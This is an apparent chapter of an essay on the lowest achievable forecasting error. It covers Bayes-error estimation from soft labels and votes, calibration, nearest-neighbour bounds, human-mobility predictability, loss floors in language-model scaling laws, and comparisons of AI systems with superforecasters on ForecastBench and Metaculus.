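For yes-or-no questions, the Bayes error is the average of min(*p*, 1 − *p*), where *p* is the true probability of "yes". In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) estimate it from soft labels, which give a probability for each possible answer. They take the smaller of the two probabilities for each item and average the results.

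Suppose ten pictures each show either a cat or a dog. The animal is certain in seven of them, and in the other three the more likely animal has a probability of 90%, 80% and 60%. The estimated Bayes error is the average probability of the less likely animal, which is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4)/10, or 7%.

The calculation needs neither the pictures nor a classifier, so a hospital could apply it to its doctors' stated confidence in each diagnosis without keeping any patient data. If the soft labels are the true probabilities, the estimate is right on average, and with 10,000 items it has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.7 percentage points of the floor.

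Real soft labels are rarely the true probabilities. For example, if doctors are overconfident and say 99% when the true figure is 90%, the estimated floor will be 1% instead of 10%. Ishida and colleagues found the same problem when they used a neural network's own probabilities as soft labels. Networks tend to be overconfident, so the estimated floor was usually too low.

Votes have a different weakness, which is that too few voters make the estimate too low. Suppose a picture is a 50–50 case, so it should contribute 0.5 to the average. With three voters, there is a one-in-four chance that all three agree, and the picture then contributes zero. Otherwise the vote splits two to one, and the picture contributes the smaller share, one-third. Its average contribution is only 0.25. With one voter it is always zero, and with 50 voters it is about 0.44.

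Ushio and colleagues prove that if each vote is an independent draw from the true probabilities, the estimate is never too high on average, and that the average underestimate is small when most items are clear. For a two-category version of the CIFAR-10 pictures, with about 50 votes per picture, it is at most 0.28 percentage points. The earlier paper's bound on the error was 55.7 points.

Ishida and colleagues offer a way to remove the shortfall. If somebody knows which answer is more likely for each item, the estimate can use the share of votes for the other answer, even when that share exceeds half. This works with a single vote per item. But someone who knows the more likely answer for every item already has an ideal classifier, and the calculation only measures how often that classifier disagrees with the votes.

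### A classifier that beat the estimated floor

Ishida and colleagues applied their method to CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human votes on each tiny CIFAR-10 picture. They split the ten categories into two groups in four ways, such as animals against vehicles. In all four, a Vision Transformer, a type of neural network, had a lower error rate than the estimated floor. Ushio and colleagues give its error rate as 0.05% on a similar two-way split. No classifier can have a true error rate below the true floor, so something was wrong with the test or the estimate.

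They first suspected that the network had in effect memorised the test, because some CIFAR-10 test pictures also appear among the training pictures. They tried a version of the test without the duplicates and another with entirely new pictures. The network did slightly worse without the duplicates and much worse on the new pictures, but its error was still below the estimated floor.

The explanation lay in how people had labelled the pictures. CIFAR-10 was built by searching for full-size photographs with words such as "frog" and only then shrinking them. The CIFAR-10H voters saw the shrunken versions and had to guess. Their disagreement therefore measures how hard it is for a person to label a small picture, which can be much harder than it is for a good network.

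Ishida and colleagues then replaced each official label with one drawn at random from the votes. If 80% of voters chose one answer for an image, a classifier that gives that answer is now wrong 20% of the time. On this test the network's error was equal to the estimated floor or slightly above it. Ishida and colleagues suggest that the network has reached or nearly reached the floor for CIFAR-10H. That is a fair conclusion about predicting a randomly chosen voter's answer, but it doesn't show how well a classifier could identify the animals.

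They got a clearer result with small greyscale pictures of clothing, for which they collected new votes. The estimated floor was 3.48%, and a standard network had an error rate of 3.85% on labels drawn from the votes. By these figures, about a tenth of the network's errors were avoidable.

### Repairing the soft labels

Ushio and colleagues wanted an estimate that would work even if people's votes or stated probabilities were distorted. They show that calibrating these inputs is not enough on its own. Suppose half of all items are clearly "yes" and half are clearly "no", so the Bayes error is zero. Giving every item a soft label of 50%, like the forecaster who said 50% every day in the town with alternating rain, is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated floor is then 50%.

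Perfectly calibrated labels that lump different items together can make the estimate of the floor too high but never too low. The labels amount to a forecast that someone could make, and the estimate is that forecast's error rate, which can't be below the floor.

To get closer to the floor, Ushio and colleagues use isotonic calibration, which relies on the order of the soft labels but not their values. It has three steps.

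1. Sort the items from the lowest soft label to the highest, and note the actual answer for each (0 or 1).
2. Find the sequence of probabilities that never decreases and is closest to those answers in squared error.
3. Average the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, using the new probabilities.

Suppose five items have soft labels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and their actual answers are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The second and third answers are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, which gives new labels of 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. The estimated floor falls from 24% with the original labels to 20% with the new ones.

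Five items are far too few in practice, because two coin tosses that happened to come up tails and then heads would look perfectly ordered and give an estimated floor of zero. Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true floor as the number of items grows, provided that a higher soft label always means a higher true probability. In simulations without further noise, the estimate remained accurate when up to about 2.5% of pairs were in the wrong order. On CIFAR-10, calibration removed most of the overestimate.

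They also checked the methods on real data, although nobody knows the true floor there, with a test that Renggli and colleagues devised in 2021. The trick is to damage the labels by a known amount. If a fraction *ρ* of the labels are replaced by coin tosses, the new floor is

$$\frac{\rho}{2} + (1-\rho) \times \text{old floor}.$$

Suppose an existing classifier has an error of 4%, so the original floor is between 0 and 4%. If coin tosses then replace 20% of the labels, the new floor must be between 10% and 13.2%, and any estimate outside that range is wrong. Isotonic calibration and Platt scaling, an older method that fits an S-shaped curve, both did well on this test for most datasets. Beta calibration did much worse on the two image datasets.

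### Which papers will a conference accept?

Soft labels can also come from experts. Reviewers for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, score each submitted paper and say how confident they are. Ishida and colleagues averaged the scores for each paper, giving more weight to confident reviewers, and used Platt scaling to convert the average into a probability of acceptance. The estimated floor was lowest for 2017, at 6.8%, and highest for 2022, at 9.6%.

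Ushio and colleagues later assembled 32,829 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025, each with an average score and a final decision, and applied isotonic calibration. The labels record the conference's decisions, not whether the papers were good, so the data can't support their description of the floor as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one.

The method estimates the lowest error for someone who predicts decisions from the average score alone. Someone who also read the reviews might do better, so 9.6% is at best an upper bound on that person's floor, which could be much lower.

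### Copying the nearest neighbour

Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that a very simple classifier can bound the Bayes error on both sides. The classifier finds the most similar past case and copies its answer. With unlimited data, there is a past case almost identical to the new one, so both have the same probability *p* of being "yes". If their answers are independent, they differ with probability

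$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p).$$

Let *r* be the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, so that the nearest neighbour is wrong with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*). Since *r* is at most one-half, 2(1 − *r*) is at least 1, so 2*r*(1 − *r*) is at least *r*. Averaging over all cases shows that the nearest-neighbour error *N* is at least the Bayes error *R*, as any classifier's error must be.

The other bound comes from averaging 2*r*(1 − *r*) when the average of *r* is *R*:

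$$N = 2R(1-R) - 2\operatorname{Var}(r) \le 2R(1-R).$$

Solving for *R* gives the full range:

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2N}}{2} \le R \le N.$$

If the long-run nearest-neighbour error is 18%, the Bayes error is between 10% and 18%. It is 10% if every case has a 10% chance of not having the more likely outcome, and 18% if 36% of the cases are coin tosses and the rest are certain.

For the Brier score, *N* gives an exact floor instead of a range. The lowest expected Brier score is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which is half of *N*, so it is 0.09 in both situations. The 100-question example from earlier, with a Brier floor of 0.1735, would have a nearest-neighbour error of 34.7%. That puts the Bayes error between 22% and 35%, and the true value is 29%.

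The lower bound depends on having enough data for the nearest neighbour to be a close match. Suppose the long-run error is 18%, but the neighbours in a small sample are poor matches and the classifier is wrong 25% of the time. The formula then gives a lower bound of 14.6%, which could be well above the real floor. This risk grows with the number of variables, because close matches become rarer. The upper bound is safer, because the classifier did achieve an error rate of 25%.

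### Patterns in a single history

Researchers in a few fields can replay the same situation, as in Music Lab's eight worlds or the twin experiments used in weather research. Most time series record events that happened only once, so analysts have to look for patterns within that one record.

Permutation entropy, which Bandt and Pompe introduced in 2002, looks only at which values are higher or lower than their neighbours. Suppose a shop's sales on seven days are 12, 15, 19, 14, 17, 21 and 16. Take each run of three days and note the order. The first run, 12, 15, 19, is low–middle–high, and the next is middle–high–low. Of the five runs, two have the first pattern, two have the second, and one is high–low–middle. The entropy of these frequencies is 1.52 bits. Six patterns are possible, and if all were equally common the entropy would be 2.58 bits, so the series scores 59% of the maximum. (A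 real analysis would need hundreds of days.)

A low score suggests that the series has some structure a forecaster could use, but the score doesn't bound the floor in either direction. A town's total rainfall since 1900 never decreases, so in a wet enough climate nearly every run is low–middle–high and the entropy is close to zero, but nobody can predict exactly how much the total will rise next week. Conversely, the output of a good random number generator scores close to 100%, even though anyone with the seed can predict it perfectly.

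Catt also objects that such single-number measures can't show how predictability changes with lead time, and recommends estimating the mutual information between the present and each future date separately. If the values are jointly normal, this requires only the correlation *ρ* between values separated by that lead time. The largest possible reduction in log loss is then −½ log₂(1 − *ρ*²) bits, and the lowest mean squared error is (1 − *ρ*²) times the variance of the series.

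Suppose a shop's monthly sales have these correlations:

| Months ahead | Correlation | Largest gain (bits) | Lowest typical error, relative to always forecasting the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 80% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 12 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 71% |

A manager could use these figures to decide that a six-month forecast isn't worth paying for. They apply only to forecasts based on the current month's sales alone. If the data are not normal, the last column still gives an upper bound on the floor, because a straight-line forecast achieves that error. If the relationship is curved, a different forecast might have a smaller error.

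More general methods don't assume normality. They estimate mutual information by, for example, sorting the values into bins and counting how often each combination occurs, and they need a lot of data. With ten bins for each variable and 1,000 pairs of values, two unrelated series will show about 0.06 bits of mutual information by chance. That is nearly as much as the true 0.07 bits in Catt's example, where each value is 0.3 times the last one plus noise. Without a correction, the estimated floor will be too low. One remedy is to shuffle one series and repeat the calculation to see how much of the estimate is due to chance.

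All these methods also assume that the future resembles the past. A pattern estimated from ten years of a shop's sales is little help in predicting sales for the month after a competitor opens next door.

### Is human movement 93% predictable?

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*. Song, Qu and colleagues (2010) used three months of mobile phone records to list the tower nearest each person in each hour. They estimated the entropy of each person's history from how often earlier sequences of places recurred. For a typical person, about 0.8 bits of uncertainty remained about the next hour's location.

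They then used Fano's inequality to convert entropy into a minimum error rate. If *e* is the error rate and there are *M* possible places, the remaining uncertainty in bits can be at most

$$-e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e) + e\log_2(M-1).$$

With 70 places and an error rate of 7%, this comes to 0.79 bits, so no method can correctly predict the location of someone with 0.8 bits of uncertainty much more than 93% of the time. This 93% limit was typical in the study and varied surprisingly little from person to person.

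A 93% ceiling on accuracy means the error is at least 7%. The true minimum error can be well above Fano's bound, as it was for the 100 questions, so there may be no method that reaches 93%. The ceiling also applies only to predictions from a person's past locations. Someone who could read the person's calendar might do better.

The figure depends heavily on how finely the study divides time. Suppose a woman changes location four times a day. A forecaster who predicts every hour that she will be in the same place as before is right about 20 times out of 24, or 83% of the time. Making the same prediction every ten minutes raises the accuracy to 140 out of 144, or 97%, though her day is no more predictable. The same forecaster is never right if the study scores only predictions of where she goes when she moves.

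Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2017) found this effect in location data from 604 people in Denmark. Limits above 90% were mostly due to people usually staying where they are for a while. The estimated limit fell to 71% for predicting a person's next place instead of their location in the next time slot.

The size of the places matters too. A phone tower can cover several square kilometres, so a person who goes from home to a nearby café may not appear to have moved. Predicting which building someone is in would be harder than predicting which tower they are near, while predicting their country would be easy. A percentage for "human predictability" therefore means little unless it is reported with the size of the places and the time interval used.

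### Sales forecasts and the naive benchmark

Businesses often compare a sales forecast's typical error with that of the naive method, which repeats the last value. If the forecast's error is 80% of the naive error, the ratio of the two is 0.8. The best possible ratio depends on how the sales behave.

Suppose daily sales vary independently around a constant level with variance *σ*². The ideal forecast is that level, and its mean squared error is *σ*². The naive forecast repeats the previous day's sales, so its error is the difference between two independent values and its mean squared error is 2*σ*². The lowest possible ratio of a forecast's root-mean-square error to the naive forecast's is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71.

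Now suppose sales follow a random walk, in which every change is permanent. The ideal forecast then repeats the last value, so the lowest possible ratio is 1. A team with a ratio of 0.8 could improve in the first case, but in the second it could only have reached that ratio by luck.

Many series are somewhere in between. If a fraction *φ* of today's departure from the normal level carries over to tomorrow, the best possible ratio is

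$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\varphi}{2}}.$$

The best ratio is 0.87 when half of the departure carries over (*φ* = 0.5). When *φ* is negative, high days tend to follow low ones, and the ratio can be far below 0.71. In the town with alternating rain, *φ* is −1 and the best ratio is zero, because the ideal forecast is always right while the naive one is always wrong. Strong weekly patterns can also lower the ratio. Therefore 0.71 is not a general limit, and treating it as one requires good evidence that the level is constant and the noise is independent.

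A second rule of thumb applies to counts. If many customers each have a small chance of buying a product on a given day and decide independently, the number sold follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If sales average 20 units a day, their standard deviation is √20, or about 4.5 units. Even a manager who knows the average exactly can't expect a root-mean-square error below that, which is about 22% of average sales.

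| Average sales | Standard deviation | As a share of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 71% |
| 20 | 4.5 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 45 | 2% |

Someone who forecasts sales of a single slow-selling product can therefore look much worse than someone who forecasts a whole chain's sales, even if both make the best possible forecasts.

The lowest achievable error can be smaller or larger than the Poisson figure, which shops sometimes treat as a lower bound. If 25 regulars each have an 80% chance of coming in, average sales are still 20, but the standard deviation is 2 instead of the Poisson figure of 4.5. The standard deviation is larger than 4.5 if customers tend to buy several units at once, or if rain keeps everyone at home on the same day. Advance orders also lower the floor, because the forecaster then knows what those customers plan to buy.

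### How well could anyone predict text?

Forecasters can also estimate the floor by measuring how errors fall as models get larger and learn from more data, and then extrapolating. AI developers do this most systematically for language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated the floor for text in 1951, long before such models existed. He asked people to guess the next letter of a passage after seeing the 100 letters before it, and to keep guessing until they got it right. He estimated from the number of guesses that between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of uncertainty remained per letter. The upper figure is an achieved score, while the lower one assumes that the guessers always tried the letters in the best possible order.

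Language models usually predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers score them by log loss in natural logarithms, with units called nats. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this formula to their losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens it was trained on. The last two terms shrink towards zero as *N* and *D* grow, which leaves *E* as the estimated floor. The formula became known as the Chinchilla law, after a model trained using these results.

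Hoffmann and colleagues estimated *E* at 1.69 nats per token. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They fitted the same formula to these results and got 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. The estimates differed mainly because Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early. This fault also made the confidence intervals for the exponents so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

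A difference of 0.12 nats sounds small, but it greatly changes how much room there seems to be for improvement. Consider a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens:

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Excess due to limited model size | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Excess due to limited data | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Predicted loss | 1.92 | 1.97 |

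The two fits give total losses within 3% of each other, but the avoidable part is 0.23 nats in one and 0.16 in the other, a difference of about 45%.

### Why the constant is fragile

The floor in such a formula is the loss of an infinitely large model with infinite data, and every real model is a long way from that. Curves with different floors can be almost identical over the range that anyone has tested. Here are two invented ones, where *x* is the size of a model relative to the smallest:

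| Relative size *x* | 2.0 + *x*<sup>−0.3</sup> | 1.8 + 1.19*x*<sup>−0.215</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 2.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.02 | 1.86 |
| Floor | 2.00 | 1.80 |

In the first three rows, the curves differ by at most 1%. An analyst with slightly noisy results from that range couldn't tell which curve was right, because a lower floor with a slower decline fits about as well as a higher floor with a faster one.

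The same thing happens with real models. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) fitted both the Chinchilla law and a second formula to the same training runs. The second formula adds the terms for model size and data and raises the sum to a power *k*, which lets the benefit of a larger model depend on how much data it has.

| Training runs | Floor, Chinchilla law | Floor, new formula |
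|---|---|---|
| Farseer (404 runs) | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| SK-Grid (134 runs) | 1.75 | 1.14 |

The new formula generally predicted the losses of larger models better. For the most distant SK-Grid runs, its average error was 0.7%, against 5.2% for the Chinchilla law. Even so, Videau and colleagues don't conclude from the Farseer result that text is almost perfectly predictable. When *k* is below 1, the avoidable part of the loss declines more slowly at large scales and can account for loss that the constant would otherwise represent. Their runs stop long before the loss levels off, so they can determine the total loss from the data but not how much of it is permanent.

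Their results also show that error bars can understate the uncertainty in the floor. When they refitted the Chinchilla law to different subsets of the SK-Grid runs, the estimated floor varied by only about 0.02, but changing the formula moved it by 0.61. A standard error like the 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues report covers noise in the data but not uncertainty about the formula.

Leaving the constant out does not solve the problem. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that, for the Pythia family of models, a fit without a floor had almost ten times the squared error of a fit with one, and nearly halved the estimated rate at which loss falls with model size. The losses clearly bend within the range that researchers can observe, but that range does not extend far enough to show where they level off.

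Some practical conclusions don't depend on the exact floor. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) compares two designs for models that handle both text and images. It fitted one shared floor for both designs, since separate floors could absorb differences between the designs that are unrelated to the data. In one design, loss on mixed text and images fell about twice as fast with computing power as loss on text did, even when the assumed floor was cut to a twentieth of its fitted value. Similarly, *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla advice on how to divide computing power between model size and data held under various changes to the original analysis.

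### Which text, and how much of it?

Even a perfect extrapolation would give the floor only for a particular task. Text becomes easier to predict when the forecaster has seen more of the preceding text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measured how the loss falls as the context grows, and different kinds of model converged on the same curve, which suggests that the decline is a property of the text. The floor for predicting the next word is therefore higher given one sentence than given the whole chapter.

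A fitted constant can also reflect the limits of the models. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, very shallow networks with a context of at most 100 tokens had a fitted floor of 2.80, compared with 1.82 for the Chinchilla results. Differences in the training text and its tokenization may explain part of the gap. But the short context alone would raise the floor, and a shallow network may be unable to learn some patterns however wide it is.

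Some of the uncertainty would disappear if the model had the right context. A model that must guess the name at the end of an email could do much better with the sender's address. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates this resolvable part of the floor from a subjective part, which no added context removes. A larger model or more training data changes neither part.

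*On the origin of neural scaling laws* raises a deeper objection, arguing that natural language has no intrinsic entropy because no true probability distribution generates it. The same problem arose with the Dutch woman, whose chance of having a child depended on the comparison group. Researchers can reduce the problem by specifying a large collection of documents and asking how well anyone could predict a document drawn from it at random, but the answer then applies to that collection and not to language as a whole.

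One of the most recent estimates, from November 2026, does specify the text. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) tested 77 public models and 98 small ones of their own on web pages collected in August 2026, which were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They measured loss per byte, roughly one letter of English, so that they could compare models with different tokens. Their central estimate of the floor is 0.317 nats (0.46 bits) per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334 nats. Shannon's lower figure was 0.6 bits per letter, but he used different texts, and the models could use much more than 100 letters of context.

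The range matters when judging a particular model. The largest models in one of the tested families, with 9.7 billion parameters, had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte. Of that loss, 25% is avoidable if the floor is at the top of the range and 42% if it is at the bottom. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues say uncertainty about the floor is the most important limitation of their results.

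## How much better forecasts of world events could get

The floor on forecasting error is hardest to estimate for elections, wars and company decisions, because each happens only once. A weather service can check its 70% forecasts against hundreds of similar days, but a forecaster who gives a candidate a 70% chance has only one election to check against, and its result is weak evidence about whether the right figure was 70% or 55%. Most ways of estimating a floor fail for the same reason. Fifty labellers can't label the result of an election that hasn't happened yet, and the closest precedent for a coup may be thirty years old and on another continent. The scores forecasters have achieved still give an upper bound on the floor, but there is almost no way to find a lower bound.

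Each set of questions also has its own floor. If the questions ask whether each of the world's governments will fall to a coup next week, the Brier floor is close to zero, because nearly every answer is almost certainly "no". If they ask only about elections with tied polls, the floor is close to 0.25. For a merger that a board has approved in secret, the floor is zero for the directors and above zero for outsiders, as with the signed order. Anyone arguing about how much better forecasts could get therefore has to specify the questions.

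### Football games and film openings

Sports games and film releases are easier to study than wars because there are hundreds of similar events. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with polls and deliberately crude models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

Their crudest football model gives the home team a 58% chance in every game, the historical average. A slightly better one also uses each team's recent record. If *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>* are the shares of their last 16 games that the home team and the visitors won, the home team's chance is

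$$0.58 + \frac{R_A - R_B}{2}.$$

If a home team won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors won 8 of theirs, the home team's estimated chance of winning is 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 70%. The simplest model for films predicts the average takings, $8.1 million, for every film. The better model uses the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opens.

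These are the root-mean-square errors:

| | Average only | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, winning margin in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Football, chance of a home win | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Baseball, chance of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Film takings, natural logarithm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The markets were only 3% more accurate than the simple models on football margins and 6% more accurate on films. In dollars, the film market was typically off by a factor of 1.9 and the model by a factor of 2.0. Even a weekly poll of 100 people, who earned three cents a prediction and had no reason to know much about football, had an error of 0.47 on home wins.

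Goel and colleagues also looked for patterns that the football market had missed. They built a model that started from the market's forecast and could correct it based on which teams were playing, but its error was still 13.3 points. They conclude that two or three facts provide nearly all the predictive power in these fields, and suggest that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction".

The choice of units makes the market's advantage look smaller than it is. Measured by squared error, the simple football model improves on the average by about 11% and the market by 16%, so the market's gain is about one and a half times the model's. For films the figures are 87% and 88%, so the market adds very little. *Corporate prediction markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2010) found that markets inside Google, Ford and a third company had squared errors as much as 25% lower than those of the companies'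 own experts. By comparison, the market's squared error was lower than the simple model's by about 6% for football margins and 11% for films. But company experts may be easier to beat than a good simple model, so the 25% doesn't mean that corporate events are more predictable.

### Reeves and Alexander

In July 2026 the writer Scott Alexander predicted that AI systems would soon forecast far better than any human. Daniel Reeves, who had worked on the 2010 study, disagreed. Reeves (2026), in *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, argues that most things people want to predict are about as hard as next month's weather. Someone can learn a little from home advantage and a tiny bit more from the star players' social media posts, but after that a game between two top teams is roughly a coin toss. Reeves expects AI to become slightly better than the best people at forecasting and vastly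 better at most other things. (A footnote allows that all bets may be off for a true superintelligence, and limits the claim to the next couple of years.)

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had already made a similar prediction, which Alexander quotes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). They think human forecasters are close to the irreducible error for geopolitical events such as elections, and that AI therefore won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams of them.

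The 2010 results support this view less than they seem to. When a market barely beats a simple model, either both are close to the floor or they lack the same useful information. The test for missed patterns covered only which teams were playing, so it could not detect a pattern in, say, players' sleep records, which hardly anyone had.

In a second post, Alexander (2026), in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, objects that sport is a special case. Leagues cap salaries and share out new players so that teams will be evenly matched, because nobody would watch a contest with an obvious winner. Against such a background, even a large advance in forecasting looks small. Knowing the teams' records improves the football forecast by 0.8, and the market adds another 0.4, so the market's contribution is half as large as that of knowing who is playing. (Alexander calls these percentage points,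 but they are points on the scoreboard.)

Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection. They recalculated the errors for the 37% of games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record. The crudest model's error rose to 15.1, but the simple model's was 13.5 and the Las Vegas market's was 13.2, so the market's advantage over the simple model stayed small. This weakens the idea that evenly matched teams fully explain the small advantage, but even a lopsided football game is much less certain than many political questions.

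Alexander's main evidence comes from Metaculus, whose questions are mostly about world events. Its professional forecasters scored about 0.13 Brier points better than a person who always says 50%, while the football market scored only 0.04 better. By this measure, the professionals have removed about three times as much uncertainty as the football market.

This comparison shows that the two sets of questions are different, but not that more improvement is possible on the political ones. Much of the 0.13 could come from easy questions. Suppose that a fifth of the answers in a set turn out to be "yes". Someone who says 20% every time gets a Brier score of 0.16, which is 0.09 better than saying 50% every time, without knowing anything about the individual questions. Alexander makes a similar point with the question of whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, which almost anyone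 can answer with 99% confidence. Such questions widen the gap between a good forecaster's score and the score from always saying 50%, but even a better forecaster could hardly improve on the good one's answers.

### Three guesses at the best possible forecaster

Alexander then tries to estimate the limit with three "anchors", each based on the size of a past improvement. The scores are on a Metaculus scale where always saying 50% gets about −20, professional forecasters get 35 and a perfect score is about 100. (This differs from the scale mentioned earlier, on which always saying 50% gets 0.) To show what the scores mean, Alexander imagines questions that a good prediction market puts at 50% and asks what probability the improved forecaster would give, on average, to the events that go on to happen.

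| Assumed gain over the best people | Score | Average forecast for events that happen | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As large as the step from simple models to markets | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| As large as the step from professionals to the best team | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| As large as the lead of chess programs over people | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

The last column follows from Alexander's figures if the forecaster is calibrated. If the forecasts *p* average 0.5, the average forecast before events that happen is 0.5 + 2 Var(*p*), and the expected Brier score is 0.25 − Var(*p*). When the average before events that happen is 54%, the variance is 0.02, so the expected score is 0.23 instead of the market's 0.25.

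The first anchor may be too high even if its assumptions are accepted. Alexander doesn't show how a gain of 3–6% becomes a score of 56. The professionals' Brier score must be about 0.12, which is 0.25 minus 0.13. Cutting their root-mean-square error by 6% would lower it to about 0.106, or 12% of the way to zero. If the scale is roughly linear in that range, the score would be about 43.

The second anchor depends on Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters. Alexander puts them at 50, a figure from the team's own track record page, which he calls "something of an advertisement". A reviewer of the post suggested 40 for messier conditions. At 40, the team's lead over the professionals would be 5 points instead of 15, and adding that lead again would give 45 instead of 65.

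The chess anchor triples that uncertain lead because chess programs can now give a top human player a head start of two or three pawns. Chess also differs from forecasting more fundamentally, because both players see the whole board, and the rules and the position determine the best move. Players can therefore keep improving until they play perfectly. The anchor was supposed to estimate whether forecasters can keep improving in the same way, but the comparison with chess assumes that they can.

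The three anchors show how much different amounts of progress would improve forecasts, and even the largest would move a 50% forecast only to 62%. None of them measures the irreducible error. Alexander presents them as rough guesses, some made with AI help, and gives a 70% chance that AI systems will far surpass the best human forecasters.

### What ForecastBench has found

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared AI systems' forecasts with people's since 2024. Its test, ForecastBench, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. Each round has 500 questions. Half come from forecasting sites, and one example is whether hostilities between India and Pakistan will kill or wound at least 100 uniformed personnel by a certain date. A program generates the other half from public data, including questions such as whether there will be more riots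 in the Philippines than usual. The human standard is a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding track records in earlier forecasting contests.

In *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions. The gap was modest by the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 report, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, in which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger gave difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate would tie with superforecasters in November 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's 2026 update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected a tie in the same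 month.

Bastani and colleagues also measured how far the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 had moved from a coin-flip score of 0.25 towards zero. The superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance and GPT-4.5 60%. But the lowest achievable score is above zero. If that floor were 0.06 for these questions, the superforecasters would have made 89% of the possible improvement, and if it were 0.08, they would have made 99%.

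In March 2026 the institute adopted a new scale, the Brier Index, which has the same problem. According to Epoch AI, it runs from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess and 100% for perfect forecasts. One formula that fits this description is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score. Under that formula, the ideal forecaster in the 100-question example, with a Brier score of 0.1735, would get only 58%.

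The change of scale didn't affect the rankings, and at first people kept their lead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters scored 80.3 on the questions from forecasting sites and the nearest AI system 75.8. (Good Judgment supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the result.)

By July 2026 superforecasters had lost most of their lead over AI systems. The AI company Lightning Rod reported that they were still first overall, with an index of 69.3, but that several systems were close behind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi's system was the best of the three. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance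 alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from forecasting sites, which no AI system had done before. These questions often call for judgment about unusual events, whereas the questions generated from data suit a machine that can look up a lot of numbers.

The superforecasters in this comparison last took part in July 2024 and answered none of the same questions as the newest systems, so the institute has to compare the two through older models that overlapped with both. It says this link becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to treating the July result as parity, partly because nobody has shown that the top systems forecast independently instead of repackaging market prices.

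Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market price when it received one along with a question. Its forecast matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its typical difference from the price was half a percentage point.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison because its ten professionals and the AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. It combines the ten best AI systems into one team and the professionals into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

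| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | – |

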